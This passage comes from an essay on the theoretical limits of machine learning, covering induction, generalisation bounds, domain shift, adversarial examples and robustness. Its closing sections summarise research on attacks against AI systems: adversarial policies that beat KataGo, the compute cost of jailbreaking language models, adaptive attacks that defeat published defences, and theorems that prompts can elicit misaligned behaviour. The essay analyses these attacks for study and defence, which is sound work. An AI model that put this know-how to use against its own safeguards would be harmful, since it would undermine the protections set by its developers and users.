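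Sterkenburg and Grünwald think both sides are looking for the wrong kind of justification. Wolpert treats a learning method as something that takes in data and produces predictions, but most standard methods also need a model, which here means a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. The user can then ask whether the method makes good use of that set, and this question has a mathematical answer.

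Suppose the porridge eater has reason to believe that only one of the three features affects the taste. Of the six bowls tasted, all the hot ones were tasty and none of the others were. Any rule based on colour or smell disagrees with "hot bowls are tasty" on at least four of the eight kinds. Only two kinds remain untasted, so each of those rules is wrong about at least two of the bowls already tasted. The hot rule is the only candidate left, and the eater can use it to predict the taste of the last two bowls. If the belief that only one feature matters is true, both predictions are right.

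More generally, let the user supply a finite set F of candidate rules and n training examples, and choose the rule with the fewest mistakes in training. On average, the error of that rule on new cases exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

√( ln|F| / 2n )

where |F| is the number of rules in the set. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. With a billion rules, it is still only 3.2. The guarantee makes no claim about how good the best rule is, but it holds whatever the truth about the labels may be. Choosing the rule with the most mistakes would bring the user close to the worst rule in F by the same reasoning. That is a reason to prefer the usual procedure, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the universe.

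Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept one lesson from Wolpert, that no method working from data alone can succeed in every situation where some other method would. Any such method has a bias that makes it unsuited to some situations.

They draw on several philosophers who think that Hume asked for too much. Elliott Sober says Hume made a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but no woman is everyone's mother. John Norton holds that there are no universal rules of induction, and that each inference is warranted by facts about its particular subject. Two of Corfield's examples fit this view well. A traveller who sees an unfamiliar animal suckling its young can infer a great deal about its anatomy from that single sighting. If the first 20 animals he sees of that species all have a bald patch,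 he should suspect a local skin disease before concluding that the whole species has one. He has more evidence for the bald patch, but less biological reason to generalise from it.

Local facts need support too, which will depend on further facts, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this may lead to an endless regress. Unlike the uniformity of nature, though, local facts are open to investigation in practice. An engineer can check whether two hospitals use the same scanner, for example.

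This account suits a classifier with one job better than it suits a chatbot. The developers of a pneumonia detector can find out how hospitals take X-rays, but the developers of a general-purpose model can't examine the local facts behind every question a user might ask. They have to hope that training taught the model enough of those facts.

### Whether the guarantees apply

Kino Zhao objects in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction* (2018) that users can't always tell whether they have a guarantee. The formula above is useless if F contains infinitely many rules, so statisticians then rely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in F can label in every possible way.

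Rules of the form "a bowl is tasty if it is hotter than c degrees", with one rule for each value of c, can label a single bowl either way. They can't label the cooler of two bowls tasty and the hotter one not, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that use a sine wave can fit any pattern of labels on as many cases as one likes, if the wave oscillates fast enough. Their VC dimension is therefore infinite, and success in training doesn't guarantee success on new cases.

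Zhao proves that no procedure can determine, for every formula of arithmetic, whether the set of rules the formula defines has a finite VC dimension. Even a procedure that could keep revising its answer, and only had to be right eventually, would fail on some formulas.

This result is about the worst case, and Zhao concedes that one can usually tell whether a particular set of rules has a finite dimension. Formulas built from addition, multiplication and exponentials always have a finite dimension, and those operations are enough to build many standard neural networks.

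A more ordinary problem is that the guarantee can be true but far too weak. The pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues trained had 6,963,081 parameters. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, the number of possible networks is finite, at 2 to the power of about 223 million. To guarantee an error within five percentage points of the best of these, the formula requires about 31 billion X-rays, but the whole study used 158,323. Goldblum and colleagues get much better guarantees by counting the bits in a compressed version of the trained network, which can be far smaller than the original. Networks like this one learned even though older theory would have predicted that they couldn't.

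All these guarantees also cover only in-distribution generalisation, which was already the less troublesome kind.

### A bound for new distributions

The best-known theorem about changed conditions comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then has to work for a new one. Let h be the filter, S the old mail and T the new user's mail. Then

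error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the two kinds of mail differ, as far as filters of this type can detect. Any two filters disagree on some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new. The term ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of filters. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new mail that any single filter could achieve.

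Suppose that h is wrong about 2% of the old mail, that ½d is 10%, and that λ is 3%. The theorem guarantees an error of at most

2% + 10% + 3% = 15%

on the new mail. The proof is short enough to follow with these numbers. Let h* be the filter with the lowest total error, and say that it is wrong about 1% of the old mail and 2% of the new.

1. On the old mail, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 2% + 1% = 3% of messages.
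2. No two filters' rate of disagreement changes by more than 10 points between the old mail and the new. So h and h* disagree on at most 13% of the new mail.
3. Wherever h is wrong about a new message, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So h is wrong about at most 2% + 13% = 15% of the new mail.

The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so the real error may be far lower. In the pneumonia example, a network could tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai X-rays more than 99.9% of the time. If the classifier could have learned to do the same, ½d is almost 100% and the theorem permits any error rate. Yet the model trained on NIH images did much better than chance at Mount Sinai. The bound counts every difference between the hospitals that the network could detect, including many that had little to do with lungs.

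A developer can estimate two of the three terms before the filter goes into use. She can estimate the error on S from labelled old mail. She can estimate the divergence by checking whether a program can tell mail from the two sources apart, which requires mail from both but no labels.

A developer cannot work out λ from unlabelled mail, however much of it she has. Suppose two new users receive exactly the same messages, a fifth of them newsletters. The same newsletters make up a fifth of existing users' mail, and those users want to keep them. The first new user does too, but the second regards them as spam. The divergence is the same for both new users because their inboxes are identical. But any filter that lets the newsletters through is wrong about a fifth of the second user's mail, and any filter that blocks them is wrong about a fifth of the existing users' mail. A filter that blocks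 only some of them splits the same 20% error between the two sets of mail. So λ is at least 20% for the second user, though it may be close to zero for the first. The developer can find out which user she has only by asking or by waiting for the user to label something.

### What happens without labels

Developers often hope to do without labels from the new setting. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might justify this:

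- the unlabelled cases in the two settings are similar;
- some rule available to the learner has a low error in both settings;
- the correct label for any given input is the same in both settings, or at least has the same probability.

The third assumption, covariate shift, is popular because it often seems plausible. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved that when covariate shift holds with only one of the other two assumptions, any method that uses no labels from the new setting can fail.

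To see why similarity matters, suppose that a program learns to recognise cars from daylight photographs and then has to work at night. A car is still a car after dark, and some rule would recognise cars in both conditions. But many rules that work perfectly in daylight give different answers at night, and the daylight photographs provide no basis for choosing the right one.

A common remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new cases. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues show that this isn't reliable in general either. They describe pairs of tasks that the learner can't tell apart, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

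Unlabelled examples from a new distribution can help a learner adapt to it. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, nearly all of these can be unlabelled examples from the new distribution, which are usually easy to collect, and the learner needs no more labelled examples than it would for an ordinary task.

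These results apply to people as well. A doctor who arrives at a hospital where "pneumonia" on a form means "possible pneumonia" can't discover this by looking at X-rays. She can ask a colleague, though, and a developer can do something similar by collecting a few labels. Ben-David and colleagues analysed how to combine a small labelled sample from the new setting with a large one from the old. The learner minimises

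α × (error on new examples) + (1 − α) × (error on old examples)

where α is between 0 and 1. Their theory gives the value of α with the best guarantee, which is never worse than the guarantee from either sample alone. In experiments on classifying the sentiment of text, intermediate values also worked better than using one sample or giving every example equal weight.

The limit is therefore one of data. It leaves the possibility claim and the method claim largely intact, but weakens the forecast more. General progress supplies plenty of text and pictures, but these may not include a hospital's own labelling conventions. If they don't, somebody has to supply the conventions or the system has to ask for them.

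### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that for some problems, stable and accurate neural networks exist but no algorithm can produce them, even with plentiful data. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Hansen compares this to Alan Turing's discovery that there are problems no computer can solve, however fast it is and however long it runs. The result challenges the possibility claim more directly than Wolpert's theorem does, because that claim requires a system that somebody could build.

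A simplified example, which isn't theirs, shows how such a thing can happen. Suppose that a scanner has to reconstruct a picture of two pixels from a single reading

y = a + (1 + t)b

where a and b are the brightnesses of the pixels and t is how much more sensitive the detector is to the second one. Many pairs of a and b fit the same reading, so the engineers ask for the pair with the lowest total brightness. If t is above zero, that pair puts all the brightness in the second pixel. If t is below zero, it puts everything in the first. If t is exactly zero, any split will do. For every value of t there is a very simple network that gives a correct picture, and it is stable, since a small error in the reading changes the picture only slightly.

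An algorithm that builds this network can measure t to any number of decimal places, but never to infinitely many. As Antun puts it, "you can never get the perfect information to build the required network". If t is zero, every digit the algorithm reads is zero, and at some point it must stop measuring and produce a network. Suppose it stops after 20 places. It would have produced the same network if t had been slightly above or below zero, with the difference first appearing in the 21st place. For a reading of 1, the correct picture is almost exactly (0, 1) in one of those cases and (1, 0) in the other. No single picture is close to both, so in at least one case the network gets a pixel wrong by about half the full brightness. If the algorithm stops later, the same problem arises for smaller values of t.

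How much this matters depends on the problem. In the example, the two candidate pictures have almost the same total brightness when t is tiny, so the algorithm nearly meets the engineers' standard. A doctor would care which pixel was bright, but she could never have learned that from a single reading. A second reading from another angle would remove the difficulty. In another problem, the two candidates might differ by a thousandth of the full brightness, and nobody would notice the error. An engineer working with pencil and paper could not get past the same row of zeros either.

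The university claimed in its announcement that AI "generally suffers from inherent limitations" because of this kind of paradox. That claim goes further than the theorem, which shows that some problems have no computable solution but doesn't show that reading X-rays or answering emails is one of them. The researchers say that algorithms can compute stable and accurate networks under certain conditions, and they next plan to work out which networks algorithms can compute. Until they have done so, the theorem is a reason not to infer that we can build a network from the fact that it exists, but it gives no estimate of how often that inference fails.

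### From theorems to "inevitable in practice"

Turing's argument provides the simplest proof that every AI system must fail at something. For any system that answers questions about whether a computer program will eventually stop, someone can write a program that asks the system about itself and does the opposite. The program runs for ever if the system answers that it stops, and stops at once if the system answers that it never stops, so either answer is wrong. Adding useless lines to the program gives unlimited further examples, so the system has infinitely many failures. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models.

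To reach a conclusion about everyday use, the argument needs another step:

1. For every computer system, there are infinitely many questions that it can't answer correctly.
2. Larger models and more data don't change this.
3. Users will meet such questions often enough to matter.

Therefore unreliable AI is inevitable in practice.

Turing's proof supports the first two premises but is irrelevant to the third. Infinitely many failures can still be rare, and few people ask a chatbot about programs written to contradict it. There are infinitely many multiples of a trillion, for example, but they make up only one in every trillion whole numbers.

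The proof also assumes that the system has to answer yes or no. If it can say that it doesn't know, it can avoid ever being wrong, though it will sometimes be unhelpful. Colbrook similarly accepts that AI systems will make mistakes, but thinks they need to be honest about how confident they are. Turing's theorem doesn't stop a system from doing that on ordinary questions, so it doesn't explain the poor discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents.

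Another argument starts from the fact that a model of finite size can't store unlimited information. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds at most 16 trillion bits. A random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so the model could memorise at most about 480 billion of them. That limit is dozens of times the number of people alive, and a model that can consult a directory needn't memorise any. The limit would matter more if a developer wanted a small model to recall every obscure fact without looking anything up.

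The known failures don't seem to result from the limits these theorems establish. Bhatia's puzzle model, for example, failed on a board one move from completion, which is an easy problem to compute. Sikka and Sikka's complexity argument also explained few of the known failures. The next section examines theorems about adversarial examples, which need similar scrutiny.

The limit set by patients with identical X-rays but different diagnoses is less exotic and probably matters more in a hospital. If 30% of the patients with a certain image have pneumonia, even the most accurate policy, which is to call them all healthy, is wrong 30% of the time. In general, no classifier can have an error below the average of

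min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the probability of the disease given the image. This limit holds in our world, for ordinary patients, and for radiologists as much as for networks. Nobody can lower it by training a better classifier on the same images, but a blood test might.

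## Small perturbations and adaptive opponents

Missing information often explains why a system fails under new conditions, but it can't explain adversarial examples, because the altered picture still shows what it showed before. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin describe a network that correctly recognised a photograph of a peacock, but classified it as a scorpion after they changed the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Similar changes led the network to classify it as a Rottweiler in one case and a toaster in another.

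Such changes almost never arise by accident, so they matter mainly when somebody wants the system to fail. Making failures rare is enough for most other purposes, but it doesn't help much against an opponent who can search for the failures that remain.

### How small changes add up

A very simple classifier can tell handwritten 7s from 3s by multiplying each pixel in a picture by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means "7". Each picture has 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Suppose each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 and a certain 7 gets a total of 2. The usual conversion turns that total into an 88% probability that the picture is a 7.

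Now lower every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1, and raise every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. (This ignores the fact that a black pixel can't get any blacker.) Each change moves the total by only 0.005, but all 784 push it in the same direction, so together they lower it by

784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92

The total is now −1.92, and the classifier assigns an 87% probability to the picture showing a 3. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly have cancelled out, typically moving the total by about 0.005 × √784 = 0.14.

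*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that adversarial examples arise mainly because models respond roughly linearly to their inputs, so many small changes add up. If a picture has n pixels, the average size of a weight is m, and no pixel may change by more than ε, an opponent can shift the weighted sum of the pixels by up to εmn. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the limit on each pixel stays the same. When the researchers changed images of 3s and 7s by up to 0.25 per pixel, a linear classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits.

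In a deep network, the effect of each pixel depends on the others, but for small changes it is roughly constant. An opponent with a copy of the network can calculate these effects with little computation, because training uses much the same method to adjust the parameters. In the example, the worst change had 28 times the effect of a typical random one. A developer therefore can't establish robustness by adding random noise to test pictures, a point that Bastounis and colleagues stress.

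However, having many pixels isn't enough to make a classifier vulnerable. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that some linear classifiers don't have the problem. The real differences between 3s and 7s also add up over all the pixels. If they averaged 0.4 per pixel in the direction of the weights, the totals for typical 3s and 7s would be almost 16 apart, and a shift of 3.92 would rarely move a picture across the boundary. Vulnerability depends on how large the opponent's change to each pixel is compared with the evidence that the pixel normally provides.

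Deep networks also depart from the linear account. Many of them are made of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its altered version don't lie on the same piece. The path between them crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. So the linear account explains how imperceptible changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't fully explain why trained networks are so sensitive to them.

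### A defect of the model or a feature of the data

One diagnosis is that adversarial examples expose a defect in the model. On this view, the network has learned the right patterns but has odd gaps between its training examples, perhaps because it had too few of them. More data and better fitting should then close the gaps.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that pictures contain faint patterns that people can't see but that do help to predict what a picture shows. A network trained only to be accurate will use these patterns, and an opponent can reverse them with a tiny change to the picture.

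Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in picture x, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an opponent changes every picture in the worst permitted way. Ilyas and colleagues focus on features that are useful but not robustly useful.

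Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked another class at random and altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then gave it the new label. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", and to a person the whole collection would look mislabelled. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

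The second network classified 63.3% of the ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. If the alterations had only exploited gaps in the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful. In a stricter version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible features pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The network still classified 43.7% correctly, which ruled out the possibility that traces of the visible features had helped.

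Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on this set produced a substantially robust network, so the vulnerability to small perturbations comes partly from the data.

This is strong evidence that fragile but real features exist. It doesn't show that they cause every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that don't exploit such features. So both diagnoses are right about some cases.

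If adversarial examples were only gaps, they should become rarer as networks fit the data better. But a fragile feature is not a mistake by the ordinary standard, because it keeps working on natural pictures until somebody interferes. It resembles a shortcut, though a shortcut such as recognising a car by the highway behind it fails once the car is in a field. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, likewise concludes that such features are more than noise in a particular training set. Greater accuracy does not require a network to drop them, so developers have to specify which changes to a picture should make no difference.

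The usual way to do this is adversarial training. Instead of the average loss on the training pictures, the developer minimises

E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is an alteration and the maximum covers every alteration the developer wants the network to withstand. In practice, the computer searches for a damaging alteration of each picture and trains the network on the result. With a simple form of this, Goodfellow and colleagues cut one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly.

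### Whether robustness costs accuracy

That improvement on ordinary pictures was unusual. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, but reduced it when there were many. They also proved that no method can avoid this loss in one simple setting.

In their setting, each case has one strong feature, which matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 if the label is +1, or −0.03 if it is −1. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

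An opponent who can move each feature by 0.06 can change an average of 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then point to the wrong label about 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1, hardly changes. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without this opponent.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong about at most a fifth of these, so it has to side with the weak features in the other four-fifths. After an attack, most cases look exactly like this, except that now the strong feature is right. The classifier sides with the weak features as before, and so it is right in at most 95% × 1/5 = 19% of cases. More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary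 error is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δp / (1 − p)

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

More data can't remove the limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. But the limit holds only if no feature is both robust and almost always right. In pictures of cats and dogs, the animal's shape seems to be such a feature, since people recognise nearly all the animals and small alterations to the pictures hardly affect their answers.

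Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust on real pictures. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in one or more colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually let the opponent change each value by no more than 0.031.

A hypothetical classifier that stored every possible picture of each class, and assigned a new picture to the nearest class, would still classify an altered cat correctly. An unaltered cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from everything else. The alteration moves it by at most 0.031, which leaves it at least 0.181 from everything else. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. The methods that gave the most robustness also had large gaps between training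 and test results, and a standard technique against overfitting narrowed them.

They have shown that the two goals don't logically conflict on these data, so the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to photographs. But the robust classifier may still be hard to learn, because no developer has every possible picture of a cat, and an algorithm may not find a network even if it exists, as the previous section explained. The distances are also less informative than they seem, because nearly any two photographs differ by more than 0.2 in some pixel. The classes would probably be just as far apart if the labels had been assigned at random.

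In practice, classifiers of the time did show the trade-off. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. Under the paper's formula for this pattern, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% would cut the size of alteration needed to fool a classifier by about two-thirds. These classifiers had no special protection, so the result counts against the forecast, at least for image classifiers of that period.

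### High dimensions and the law of robustness

Other theorems derive vulnerability from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a sphere of radius 1 whose northern and southern halves are separate classes. On a globe, most places are far from the equator, but in 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of points lie within 0.1 of the plane through the equator, so a small push can move nearly any point into the other half.

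This example is weak evidence about errors, because a point pushed across the equator belongs to the other class and a classifier is right to change its answer. Adding invisible noise to a picture of a peacock, by contrast, doesn't change what the picture shows. A stronger result covers two classes that form separate spheres, one inside the other. If a classifier gets a small fixed share of points on a sphere wrong, then in high dimensions the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake is about 1/√n of the radius, where n is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, that is about a hundredth of the radius. An error rate too low for anyone to notice in ordinary use can therefore leave almost every case open to attack.

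The size of the network matters too. Bastounis and colleagues describe a theorem in which every accurate network of a given size is unstable on certain data, though a larger network can be both accurate and stable. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave this idea a general form in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each consisting of d numbers. Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A smooth model has a small L. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, Bubeck and Sellke proved that

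L ≥ √(nd / p)

A model can therefore have an L of around 1 only if it has about n × d parameters. This smooth fit needs d times as many parameters as just fitting the examples, which can take as few as n.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels. So

nd = 60,000 × 784 ≈ 47 million

This theorem does not rule out a network with 47 million parameters fitting the digits smoothly. With 470,000 parameters, L would be at least about 10, so a small change in the picture could have ten times as much effect as in the larger network.

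For small networks, the law is a limit that no training method can overcome. Larger networks can escape this limit, and developers are already adding parameters, but the law gives only a necessary condition for robustness. A network with enough parameters may still learn a function that is far from smooth, and ordinary training doesn't require smoothness.

The formula also requires more parameters as the data grow. For CLIP's 400 million training pictures, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, it gives 60 trillion parameters, far more than CLIP had. That figure is probably much too high, because real pictures don't vary freely in every pixel. The corners of an MNIST picture, for example, are nearly always black. If the digits vary in only about 20 independent ways, 1.2 million parameters would be enough for them.

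The theorem also requires that the inputs be spread out roughly as points are on a high-dimensional sphere, that the labels contain some noise, and that the model fit the labels closely enough to fit part of that noise. If training stops before that point, the theorem doesn't apply, though opponents may still be able to fool the model.

### The record on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is the usual measure of progress against small perturbations. In the standard test, the opponent may change each colour value by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, and a picture counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under a fixed set of strong attacks. In 2018 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues reached about 45% on attacked pictures with adversarial training. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.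 The MeanSparse technique then raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%. The best networks classify nearly all unaltered pictures correctly.

This is real progress on a problem that discouraged many researchers, but it came from people who worked on it directly, so it supports the method claim much more than the forecast.

Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robustness improves with the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of the artificial pictures added to that data. The trend they fitted rises slowly and levels off at about 90%. They concluded that making networks bigger is not a practical way to improve much on their result.

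If accuracy levels off at 90%, part of the missing 10% is a fault in the test rather than a permanent defect in the networks. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. At this strength, some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer clearly shows the object named in its label, and no classifier should get those pictures right.

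This is compatible with the finding that the classes in CIFAR-10 are far apart. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between pictures in the collection, and an altered picture can look ambiguous to a person without resembling any of the others pixel by pixel. The gap between 75% and 90% is still a failure of the networks, as is any weakness against alterations the test doesn't permit, such as a rotation or a sticker. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of alterations depends on the application.

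### Go programs that lose to weak players

Researchers fix the rules of the CIFAR-10 test in advance, but a real opponent can study a defence and then look for a way round it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang and colleagues, reports a test of a Go program against such an opponent.

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any professional. Wang and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it, letting them practise freely against a copy. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though human amateurs could easily beat them. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the approach also worked against other top Go programs.

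In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested the optimist's argument that KataGo was vulnerable because it had never trained against this kind of play. They examined one version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, another that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a third built on a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the old adversaries, but none withstood new adversaries trained specifically against it. Most of the new adversaries that won reliably exploited the same general weakness in a different form.

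This is some of the strongest evidence against the forecast. Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings, since the rules never change and a program can play itself any number of times, which already trains it against an opponent. Yet KataGo's superhuman average performance did not remove the weakness. The retrained versions learned to handle the positions they had seen without learning the general lesson, which shows that covering more positions in training can fail to help with new ones.

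The result doesn't count against the possibility claim, because amateurs who understand the weakness don't share it, so a Go player without it can exist. It doesn't settle the method claim either, because Tseng and colleagues tested three defences with limited computing power. More computing power might have helped the defender, but it might also have helped the opponent.

### The cost of an attack

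General progress helps attackers as well as defenders, because either can use a better model to find weaknesses, and the attacker may find them first. Bastounis and colleagues quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which says that a better understanding of models' internals has advanced both attacks and defences "without a clear winner."

Security engineers have long accepted that a determined opponent can break most systems, so they ask how much work it would take. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the same question to language models. They object to the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of attempts. If one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, the attack success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both, though the second takes ten times as much effort to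 break.

If every attempt costs c and has the same probability p of succeeding, an attacker spends c/p on average before succeeding. At one cent per attempt and a success rate of one in a thousand, the average cost is $10. That will deter an attacker playing a prank but not one who expects to gain $1,000. To deter the second attacker, the developer has to push the success rate below one in 100,000 or make each attempt more expensive. An honest user might never notice failures at either rate.

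Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations that each attack required. They used 200 harmful requests from a standard test, three types of attack, and models with up to 8 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so the figures include its mistakes. The table gives the average number of operations, in trillions, at which half the requests had succeeded. "Not reached" means that fewer than half succeeded within ten steps.

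| Model | Most expensive attack type | Cheapest attack type |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after further training on preferences | 521.2 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached | 21.2 |
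| The same model with extra safety training | 189.0 | 24.5 |

The most compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much computation against the larger Qwen2.5 model, but this supports the forecast less than it seems to. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each attempt takes roughly 14 times as much computation, and only a little of the increase comes from greater resistance. A sensible attacker would in any case use the method that needs the least computation, and that requirement rose only 2.8-fold.

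Further training didn't consistently make models harder to attack either. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after it had learned from example answers, and the two later stages halved the cost of the cheapest attack. Qwen3's extra safety training made the cheapest attack slightly more expensive, but the most expensive attack, which had previously failed on most requests, became more successful. The cost also varied about fivefold between categories of harm within a single model, so an average can hide a category that is cheap to attack.

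All these attacks take little compute in absolute terms. Judging by the running times that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, even the most demanding attack took about one to three minutes per request on a single graphics card. Their models are small and openly available, so the results don't show how much compute it takes to attack a leading commercial model. They do show that attacks can take less compute as a model goes through more training, which one wouldn't expect from the forecast.

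The measured effort needed to break a defence is also only an upper limit, because somebody may find an easier attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that tested 12 recent defences. Most of the developers had reported failure rates near zero against opponents who didn't adapt, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Theorems about language models

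Some researchers have tried to prove that no defence of a language model can be complete. Yotam Wolf and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

P = (1 − α) P₊ + α P₋

Here P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and α is the weight of the badly behaved part P₋. Training can make α very small. The theorem assumes that the two parts differ detectably in the text they would produce, by at least some fixed amount per sentence. Under this assumption, if α is above zero, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour, and longer prompts can do so with greater probability.

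Suppose each sentence of a prompt can add enough evidence to double the odds in favour of the badly behaved part. If α is one in a million, 20 sentences make the odds about even, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If better training reduces α a millionfold, to one in a trillion, the prompt only has to be twice as long, at 40 sentences.

The conclusion therefore depends on α never reaching zero and on the prompt being as long as necessary. The theorem does not cover a developer who limits the length of prompts or checks the model's answers with separate software. It also proves only that a suitable prompt exists, and gives no direct estimate of how hard it would be for an attacker to find. Nobody knows how well a fixed mixture of two parts describes a real model, which may learn to respond cautiously to suspicious prompts.

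Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a narrower kind of defence, a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. They prove that such a wrapper can't have all three of these properties:

- it is continuous, so that similar prompts lead to similar rewritten prompts;
- it leaves every safe prompt unchanged;
- it makes every result safe.

To see why, suppose that every prompt has a harm score, that a prompt is safe if its score is below 0.5, and that one can move smoothly from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 along the way. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave the prompt that scores exactly 0.5 unchanged, so that result is not safe.

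As Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge, a single prompt exactly on the threshold may do no harm. If the model's response at that point is a polite refusal, the theorem is true and nobody need care. They also prove a stronger result, that a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold if

G > ℓ(K + 1)

where G is how steeply the harm score rises at the threshold, K is the most by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the most by which the score changes per unit of distance that the wrapper moves a prompt. For one small model they estimated G at 5, ℓ at 1 and K at 1, so the condition holds, because 5 is more than 2. However, they derived ℓ and K from an imaginary wrapper. If a wrapper moves prompts in the direction in which harm falls fastest, ℓ is at least as large as G and the condition fails.

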